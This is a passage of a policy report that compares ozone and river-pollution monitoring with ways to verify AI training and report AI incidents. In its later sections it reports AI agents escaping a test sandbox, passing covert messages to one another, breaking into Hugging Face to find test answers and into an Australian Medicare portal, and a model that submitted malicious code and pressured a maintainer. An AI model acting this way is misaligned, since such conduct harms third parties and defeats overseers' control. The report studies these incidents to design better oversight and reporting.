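In 2021 scientists reported that emissions had fallen, with eastern China's back to about their pre-2013 level by 2019. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) reports worldwide emissions of about 45,000 tonnes a year (±10,000) in 2019 and 2020, down from 67,000 in 2014–2016. The drop fits a successful crackdown, although public scrutiny may have frightened some producers into stopping before an inspector arrived.

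The total damage is hard to estimate. The same paper cites an estimate that illicit use added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to the air from 2012 to 2019. Much of the gas stayed in the foam, from which it will leak for decades, and estimates of that amount range from 146,000 to 1,320,000 tonnes. The stations could detect a change of 13,000 tonnes a year in the air, but they offered little help in measuring the gas inside buildings.

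Detection was also slow. Emissions began to rise after 2012, the first paper appeared in 2018, and scientists identified the location in 2019. Despite the delay, they could still detect the CFC-11 released in 2013 because the gas lasts half a century in the air.

### Blind spots and who pays for the stations

Rigby's team attributed at least 40–60% of the global rise to eastern China. The rest might have come from there too, because both estimates have wide margins of error, or from a region that no station covered. To locate emissions, scientists need an instrument that takes frequent samples within a few hundred or a couple of thousand kilometres of the source. Large parts of Africa, South America, the Middle East, India and Russia have none close enough. An article in The Conversation (2019) concluded that governments should expand the network.

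Global emissions of HCFC-141b, the legal substitute for CFC-11 in foam, rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2021, although governments reported making and using less of it. Scientists could estimate regional emissions only for north-western Europe, eastern Asia, the United States and Australia, which together accounted for about 30% of the world total in 2020. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* therefore could not identify where the rise came from. Old refrigerators reaching the scrapyard or unreported production could explain it.

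Another discrepancy concerns HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Governments and companies had pledged to capture and destroy it, but measurements show that about 17,200 tonnes escaped in 2019 and 16,500 in 2020, roughly eight times the expected amount. The treaty exempts chemicals used as raw materials, which makes such cases harder to judge. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* explains that anyone who finds CFCs in the air must first subtract what leaks from these permitted uses.

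The Montreal Protocol's members do not jointly fund the main monitoring networks. NOAA runs one from its own budget. The other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, relies heavily on NASA funding, with contributions from Britain, Australia and other countries that run stations. Japan and South Korea pay for much of the work at their stations, Hateruma and Gosan.

Checking governments' ozone reports therefore depends largely on one government, the United States. In 2025 the White House proposed to stop funding NOAA's climate laboratories, including the one that discovered the CFC-11 problem. Congress rejected the cut in the budget it passed in January 2026, and NOAA was still publishing ozone measurements in November. But an administration can propose the same cut every year, and any gap in the record would be permanent because nobody can go back and sample the air from the missing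 period.

### Why nobody can take an air sample of AI training

The chemists succeeded because CFC-11 survives for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so they could estimate global emissions from measurements at a few remote sites. Wind also carries the gas across borders, so they could detect emissions from China by collecting air in South Korea, without China's permission.

Training an AI model releases nothing like this. Chips draw electricity for weeks or months and turn it into heat, which disperses within hours. The finished model is a file that fits on ordinary storage drives and gives no outward sign of its existence. If a company or government keeps it for its own use, nothing builds up that an outsider could measure to work back to the training.

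Existing laws rely on what companies declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and Britain's voluntary arrangements. None included an independent way to verify the training compute a company reports, or to check whether it has reported every relevant training run.

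In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, which are checking that declared work is what the company says it is and ruling out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The Ozone Secretariat's comparison of import and export records deals with declared chemicals, while the CFC-11 stations detected undeclared production.

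Compute accounting is the closest equivalent to the chemists' calculation. Verifiers work out how many hours of work a data centre's chips could have done, subtract the hours they can confirm, and check whether the remainder is large enough to hide a forbidden training run.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, would take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would need about 8% of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would need to confirm more than 92% of the site's work, and that share rises whenever chips get faster or developers learn to train with fewer operations.

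### Substitutes for the air sample

Researchers have proposed several sources of evidence. Ansari rates the hardware methods on a four-point scale, from usable now to speculative. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge many of the same methods on how long they would take to develop. Most of the evidence that is available today is about equipment and says little about what the equipment does:

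| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Roughly how much computing power a buyer has | What the chips do, or where smuggled ones went | Sellers have records now |
| Power use | That a site is running a lot of equipment | Whether the work is AI training | Now for rough detection, according to Ansari |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | What goes on inside, or small sites | Now, but Baker and colleagues consider them only a supplement |
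| Reports by cloud providers | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Work in a developer's own data centre | Now for billing records, soon for customer checks |
| Inspections | How many chips are on site | What they compute, unless inspectors can examine the work | Now, if governments grant access |
| Checks built into chips | How many operations a chip has done, perhaps on which program | Anything about older chips without the feature | Years of development |

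Chip sales are the most promising place to start. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, much as a limited number of chemical companies made CFCs, and governments could count chips as they counted CFCs, by adding production and imports and subtracting exports. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. But a tonne of CFC-11 does its damage once, while a chip can be used repeatedly, both for harmless work such as running a hospital's software and for training a forbidden model. Sales records also stop at the first buyer. Ansari notes that American export controls assume officials can detect chips that reach China through third countries, but provide no way to do so.

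Power companies already meter what a site consumes, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is a steady 150 kilowatts, which would be easy to hide in a medium-sized factory. Today's largest training runs use far more power and would be hard to conceal, at least while they stay on one site. However, power data cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

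Cloud providers know how much computing their customers use, because they bill for it. Software trained on records such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, or about 500 mistakes in 10,000 jobs, but the customers in those tests were not trying to hide what they were doing. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see anything unusual. The bigger gap is that several leading developers own their data centres, so no outside provider could report on them.

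### Inspectors and checks inside the chip

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Arms control treaties contain many precedents for this kind of inspection, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) describe one in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In the paper's data on 33 treaties, countries in two-party agreements inspected each other 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation about half the time.

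Forbidden computing is harder to recognise than missiles. To find out what a data centre's chips were doing, inspectors could require it to log its work, then rerun a random sample of the entries and compare the results. The company would have to hand over its code and data, so both sides would want the rerun to happen on computers that neither could tamper with or copy from. Scher and Thiergart say such jointly trusted facilities would be hard to achieve.

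A cruder method, limiting the data that chips exchange, may be more promising. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Without seeing any code, an inspector could cap the rate at which each group of, say, 128 chips exchanges data with the outside world. The chips could still answer questions, but large-scale training would be very slow. Reinforcement learning, however, consists largely of producing answers, so the cap might slow it much less.

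National reports could also be checked with hardware on the AI chips themselves. Engineers have designed small circuits that count operations against an allowance, and Ansari calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of a modern AI chip. Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years until enough of the new chips are in use, so the earliest realistic date is about the end of 2031. Existing chips have counters, but their makers added them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably falsify the readings. An alternative is to attach a sealed monitoring device to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

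Ansari notes that a rule about chip design would be enforceable because chip-making is now concentrated in a few companies, but he expects that concentration to weaken over roughly the period the technology needs to develop. The methods that a treaty between rivals would depend on most are the least developed.

People are another source of evidence, as they were in the campaigners' interviews in China. A secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. The first two could start with little preparation. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are, and whether they risk prison for talking.

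Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest combining the methods in a new international organisation. Its members would continuously share data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and inspectors would visit when something looked odd. They model this on the network of 337 facilities that monitors for nuclear tests. The AI version would be less independent, because power and cloud data come from the country under suspicion or its companies, while seismometers on other continents can detect an underground explosion.

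Their proposal for starting an inspection is stronger. Unusual readings would trigger a visit automatically, without an accusation, because governments rarely demand inspections of a country with a powerful ally. The Ozone Secretariat already does something similar when it refers a discrepancy to the Implementation Committee.

Recruiting the inspectors would be difficult. According to the same researchers, international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

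### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

For now, the most developed outside checks on AI companies are voluntary. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Among other things, it cited evidence that the models were poor at acting covertly.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling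 out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were, which is a good argument for outside review. But this review was fragile because Anthropic had the right to redact or block it, though it did neither.

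Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess. The deeper access soon proved useful. In November, five days after the announcement, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

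Closer access also meant that more confidential information had to be protected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied that review, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered, but readers cannot weigh the missing evidence.

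In some ways METR knows far more about Anthropic than Rigby's team knew about any Chinese foam factory, since it can read internal documents and question staff. But METR has this access only because Anthropic granted it, while the scientists at Gosan didn't need Beijing's permission to take their measurements. Several research groups, including some in China, could also repeat the CFC-11 calculation from published measurements. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the November assessment, so a government that distrusts American companies would have to trust METR, an American non-profit.

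## Accident alarms between neighbouring states

European governments run separate alarm systems for accidents because people who drink from a river need to hear about a spill before it reaches them, whereas chemists could take years to trace the illegal CFC-11. Two disasters in 1986 shaped most of these systems. They are environmental law's closest equivalent to the warnings that governments would want after a serious AI incident.

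### The Rhine alarm plan

On 1 November 1986 a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel, Switzerland. The firefighters' water washed between ten and thirty tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine, which flows through France, Germany and the Netherlands. The chemicals killed eels and other fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream, and governments there complained that the Swiss had warned them late. Ministers from the Rhine countries then commissioned a computer model to forecast how a spill will travel, according to CHR, the commission that studies the river's hydrology. The stakes were high because about 60 million people in nine countries live in the Rhine's catchment, according to Schulte-Wülwer-Leidig, Gangi and colleagues in *Transboundary Cooperation and Sustainable Development in the Rhine Basin*.

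The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine, whose French initials are CIPR, runs the alarm plan. CIPR's *Actualisation du système PIAR web* (2024) sets out the current rules. Seven alert centres divide the river between them, from Basel to Lelystad in the Netherlands. Some are police stations and others are environment or water offices, but all must have trained staff on duty at all times. The centre that covers the stretch where someone first notices the pollution must send the first report. It has three kinds of message to choose from:

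- A warning goes to every centre downstream when the pollution is serious.
- An information message also goes downstream. Centres use it when the river is in no real danger but the press or the public may think it is.
- A search notice goes to every centre upstream when nobody knows where the pollution came from.

Centres that receive a warning have an hour to confirm that they have read it. If one doesn't, the sender must repeat the warning by another route. If the web system fails, staff send an email whose subject line begins with "SOS" and the river's name in three languages, and if email fails too, they telephone. Everyone fills in the same form, but a centre that cannot identify the chemical may leave that part blank, because finding out would delay the message. The centres keep a log of every message and hold regular exercises.

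The plan also tells staff roughly how much pollution justifies a report. These are a few of the guide values:

| Substance | Daily average in the river (micrograms per litre) | Amount discharged in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1 | 50 kg |
| Cyanide | 5 | 250 kg |
| Arsenic | 10 | 500 kg |
| Any single pesticide | 0.3 | 15 kg |

The two columns express the same limit in different ways. The commission's experts calculated the second from the first, using the river's flow in a dry period:

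amount = concentration × flow × time

The published figures imply a flow of about 580 cubic metres a second. At that flow, a pesticide concentration of 0.0003 grams per cubic metre adds up to about 15 kg in a day. A factory manager knows how much has leaked out of a tank, and a chemist at a riverside station knows its concentration in the water, so each can tell whether the spill has passed the limit. Staff can still report smaller spills if they think it wise.

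The polluter usually supplies the discharge figures, but may not know how much escaped or may not want to disclose it. Six stations between the Swiss and Dutch borders measure the concentrations, so the authorities do not have to rely on the polluter. The stations also run continuous tests on living organisms, which can react to poisons that chemists did not test for. If staff at the Dutch border find something that nobody has reported, they send a search notice, and the centres upstream have to reply. The centre that started the search then tells all the others what it found.

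Meanwhile the computer model forecasts when the pollution will arrive, and water companies use the forecast to close their intakes in time, according to CHR's *Rhine Alarm Model 1990-2000*. Water moving at a metre a second would take about eight days to get from Basel to the Dutch border, so waiting an hour for a receipt uses little of the warning time.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station, north of Stockholm. His colleagues first suspected a leak at their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. Then they found radioactive dust outside the buildings, and other places in Sweden reported it too.

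Swedish scientists concluded from the mixture of radioactive substances on their air filters that the source was a damaged reactor, not a bomb test, and traced it to the Soviet Union using the winds of the previous days. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. Soviet television broadcast a short statement on Monday evening, almost three days after the explosion.

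Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect a month later. A state must notify others if an accident on its territory, or in its nuclear activities elsewhere, releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. It must do so "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state must then supply what its neighbours need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather and its own radiation measurements. Every member names an authority and a contact point, and the agency keeps its own contact point open day and night.

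The convention has no equivalent of the Rhine's guide values, so the government of the country where an accident happens decides whether it might affect other states. The duty to report also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. In the autumn of 2017, some thirty years after Chernobyl, stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, that no government had reported. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but the Russian government denied being the source and no state ever admitted to it.

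Chemical plants come under a third agreement, the 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents. Its members negotiated it in the same UN commission for Europe that hosts the Air Convention. They must warn neighbouring countries without delay of any accident that could harm them. Before any accident, they must also identify plants that hold more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine, and tell any country that an accident there could affect. The countries can then prepare compatible emergency plans. The convention does not cover nuclear accidents or military sites.

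### Who told whom about the Hugging Face breach

AI's nearest equivalent of Sandoz so far took place in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff wanted to measure how good two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, were at hacking. They had therefore switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them, although nobody had asked them to.

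Most of the warnings in the weeks before the breach never left OpenAI:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
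| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw the agents used |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, announces it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the hacking test |
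| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the technical report |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion that OpenAI, the source, had missed. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face could say that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but not whose system it was. The company had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Paganini's *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026) reports that the FBI had heard about the attack well before OpenAI noticed its part in it.

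On the Rhine, the announcement of 16 July would have been a search notice, requiring every possible source upstream to check its records and reply. OpenAI's staff read the announcement and got in touch, but at first they were worried about being victims. They made the connection three days later, after an unrelated alert, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same credentials. Neither company could have identified the culprit from its own evidence alone. Without the unrelated alert, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

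On 21 July OpenAI disclosed which models were involved, that it had turned the safeguards off for the test and that the agents had tried to get the answers, but outsiders wanted more detail. Forlini's (2026) headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts the two companies' accounts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by two lawyers at the research group LawAI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), lists what nobody outside OpenAI knew, including how long the company had taken to notice and whether it had seen anything similar before.

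OpenAI answered both questions in August. It described the signs its staff had seen since May and conceded that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the people in charge of incident response had not understood that agents were exchanging messages, or why that mattered. OpenAI had commissioned help from the security firm CrowdStrike and two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found the place where the others left messages and 700 had joined the attack.

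Most readers learned from the August report that the seemingly sudden escape was the last of several, after two months in which staff had dealt with each sign separately. The report is unusually candid for a company writing about itself, and no law required OpenAI to write it.

### A breach in Australia, and a British test

The Hugging Face breach was an accident between two companies that do much of their business in the United States. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government computer system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

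On 19 June an internal agent was researching medical spending. When it could not get the data it needed from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent took both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the problem on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

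OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September after a call with Sam Altman. He said the delay was far too long and the way OpenAI reported it was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He also wanted an inquiry to establish why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. He dated it to 18 July, but OpenAI and the released documents put it in June.

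In this case, nobody was monitoring the equivalent of the river. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but the Australian government learned of its own intruders only because OpenAI searched old records and then chose to tell it. Canberra's slow response was a separate failure, and an easy one to fix. If each side had known in advance which office to call, the email would not have sat for a day and a half in an inbox meant for the public.

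Governments can also cause such accidents. In July 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintains it. The institute said no harm resulted. In October it published an investigation, and Anthropic published its own assessment, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because a state ran the test that went wrong, a treaty would have to cover government laboratories as well as companies.

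### What companies have to report

Governments cannot warn one another about accidents they have not heard of. The Swiss authorities could learn of a spill because factories on the Rhine need permits to discharge waste, and no nuclear reactor runs without its government's knowledge. For AI, the first link in the chain is a law that makes companies report. The existing rules compare with the two older alarm systems like this:

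| Arrangement | What triggers a report | How fast | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine plan | A sudden spill that could harm the river, with numerical guide values | At once, with a receipt within an hour | Every centre downstream |
| 1986 nuclear convention | A release that could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | The states affected and the atomic energy agency |
| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, under a code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
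| California | Injury, death or catastrophe, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A state emergency office, or police or safety agencies if lives are in danger |
| New York, from 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | The state |
| US–China channel | An "incident", so far undefined | "Swiftly" | The other government |
| Singapore's pilot | Failures and near misses | Voluntary | Whoever runs the pilot |

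None of the AI laws requires a company to tell a foreign government, or even the victim, about an incident. OpenAI could have met every duty in the table without telling Australia.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. Arnold and Llerena explain why the Hugging Face breach may not meet the law's definition of such an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already suffered harm, and stolen data would not be enough for any of them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths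 or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

It is arguable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means they could find. The test was designed to provoke hacking, though not of a real company. The breach showed skill that could one day contribute to a catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the duty is unclear, while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. In practice the state's own view matters most. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

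Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event raises the risk of catastrophe, only after a long investigation. Reporting is supposed to set off that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the results first. The Rhine plan handles the same problem by letting a centre leave the name of the chemical blank.

A workable alarm for AI could use two thresholds, as the river's does. A victim would report any confirmed break-in by an AI agent, as a measuring station reports a concentration. A developer would report any agent that reached a network its testers had closed off, as a factory reports a leak. Either event can be established in a day or so without deciding what the model was trying to do.

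A likely objection is that officials would receive too many reports to handle. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, and agents often cross small boundaries in tests. People who see many alerts start to discount them, as the on-call team did when it let the test continue in June. The distinction between warnings and information messages would help. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that a company send a short notice at first and a full report once it has dealt with the emergency. They would also let companies report routine events periodically, with names removed.

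The EU's rules are broader than California's because they cover serious harm to property and fundamental rights as well as injury. The code of practice that most leading developers have signed gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before a company puts it on the European market, an exemption that would probably have covered OpenAI's research prototype. Arnold and Llerena point to a useful provision in Article 78, which lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A report to Brussels could therefore reach Washington or Canberra, though the EU would not be obliged to share it.

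The United States has no federal equivalent. KQED notes that there is no general requirement to disclose such events to the public, and the White House accord deals mainly with companies' internal controls. In the Hugging Face case, the federal process consisted of a victim reporting a crime. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. That may have been enough this time, but it depended on the company's judgement.

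OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company has a commercial reason to want this, because it has already borne the consequences of disclosure and some competitors have not. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, but KQED is right that the other developers' silence does not prove they had no incidents.

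Reports are also hard to combine when every authority asks for different facts. In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for incident reports with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, such as the date, a description and the kind of harm. It resembles the Rhine's standard form, but it does not oblige anyone to send a report. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which software compiles from news stories, and volunteers maintain a separate AI Incident Database. Researchers can use both to study trends, but neither can work as an alarm because they only cover incidents that have already been publicised, and the Medicare breach received no publicity for 97 days.

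### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are rivals, unlike the Rhine countries, which had good relations. This makes an alarm between them both harder to agree on and more valuable. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. He said Americans would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and expect an indictment or sanctions. A Chinese company attacked by an escaped American agent would see the same evidence and could draw the same conclusion. If Beijing believed it, a prompt message from Washington might prevent retaliation.

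The United States proposed the AI incident alert system that it discussed with China in September, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads on the subject. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the system at their Washington summit days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except in what they call the incidents. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" (short for "super intelligence"), and the Chinese State Council promised one for "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a regular dialogue, with the next session due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

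In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to warn each other quickly of a serious incident involving their own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Nor had they announced a date for the November talks.

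Compared with the Rhine plan, the channel so far has little beyond an agreed purpose. It sets no threshold for warnings, so each side can decide that an embarrassing accident is too minor to warn about. It may have contact points, but they are not public. The duty to warn is a political promise. Each government's warnings would also depend on what its own companies tell it, and under current American law a company in OpenAI's position would not have to tell the US government anything.

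The lack of a threshold could do harm in the other direction too. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government that receives a warning also has to judge whether the sender is being honest or preparing an excuse. Staff on the river can check a warning by testing the water. Beijing could check an American warning against what Chinese companies had found in their own systems, as Hugging Face and OpenAI compared credentials, but only if the agents had left traces there and someone had found them.

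Several researchers trust regular contact more than a hotline. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the American and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before they need an emergency line. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss encounters at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides gain something practical.

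The maritime talks are an encouraging precedent with one large flaw, which is that a political dispute can stop them. China suspended them in August 2022 to protest against the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. During the suspension, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call about it. The Rhine system's one-hour limit for confirming receipt guards against this kind of silence, but it works because the messages go to night-shift technicians, who have no reason to refuse them. An AI channel would probably be more reliable if cybersecurity officials ran it and ministers stayed out of the first exchange.

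Warnings about AI also carry a risk that warnings about mercury do not. If an alert explains how an agent broke in, other attackers could use the same method until someone repairs the software. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw privately on 6 July, which is normal practice. If two rival governments both had large hacking operations, a government sending an early alert to the other would have to disclose only that something had happened, roughly when and to whom, and hold back the method until the software's maker had fixed the flaw. The recipient would still know enough to search its own systems.

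### Singapore's pilot and near misses

Singapore has chosen a voluntary pilot in which companies can report failures and near misses. It is weaker than the Rhine plan because nobody has a duty to warn and no outside instrument would reveal what a company left out. But it invites reports of events that harmed no one, which California's definition mostly excludes.

A voluntary scheme can draw out that kind of information, as it has in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. Pilots report in large numbers because the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

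AI companies currently have an incentive to stay quiet because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, a firm that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't. A pilot reporting scheme that promised confidentiality might have prompted OpenAI to file a report after its staff dealt with the compromised service on 5 July, six days before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, although OpenAI has no evidence of a link with the July attack. If anyone had considered the two incidents together at the time, Hugging Face would have been the obvious company to warn.

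In September OpenAI announced its own framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, but it covers only OpenAI's models. Airlines can learn from their competitors' near misses because all the reports go into one collection. A pilot scheme in a small country will need several of the large American and Chinese developers to take part before AI developers can learn from each other in the same way.

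## Why states agreed to cut, and where monitoring alone was not enough

Governments can measure a shared harm for decades without agreeing to reduce it. Thirteen East Asian countries have monitored acid rain together since 2001 but have never agreed on emission limits. EMEP's members, however, later signed a series of protocols on emissions, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol ended almost all production of CFCs. Scholars disagree about why the outcomes differed.

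### Experts and interests

The political scientist Peter Haas gives much of the credit to scientists, whom he describes as an "epistemic community", a network of specialists in several countries who agree on what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) he conducted more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN's environment programme has its headquarters. He concluded that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials collected the evidence on CFCs, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. In his account, their most important success was with the US government and DuPont, because other governments and companies then had to respond to what those two did.

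Haas's account explains why governments changed their views over time. It is less helpful on why British and American officials, who had access to much the same science, took opposite sides for years. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, start from what each country had to gain. They ask how badly the pollution hurts a country and how much of its national income it would have to spend on cuts. The answers sort countries into four groups:

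| | Cuts are cheap | Cuts are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The country suffers a lot | Pusher | Intermediate |
| The country suffers little | Bystander | Dragger |

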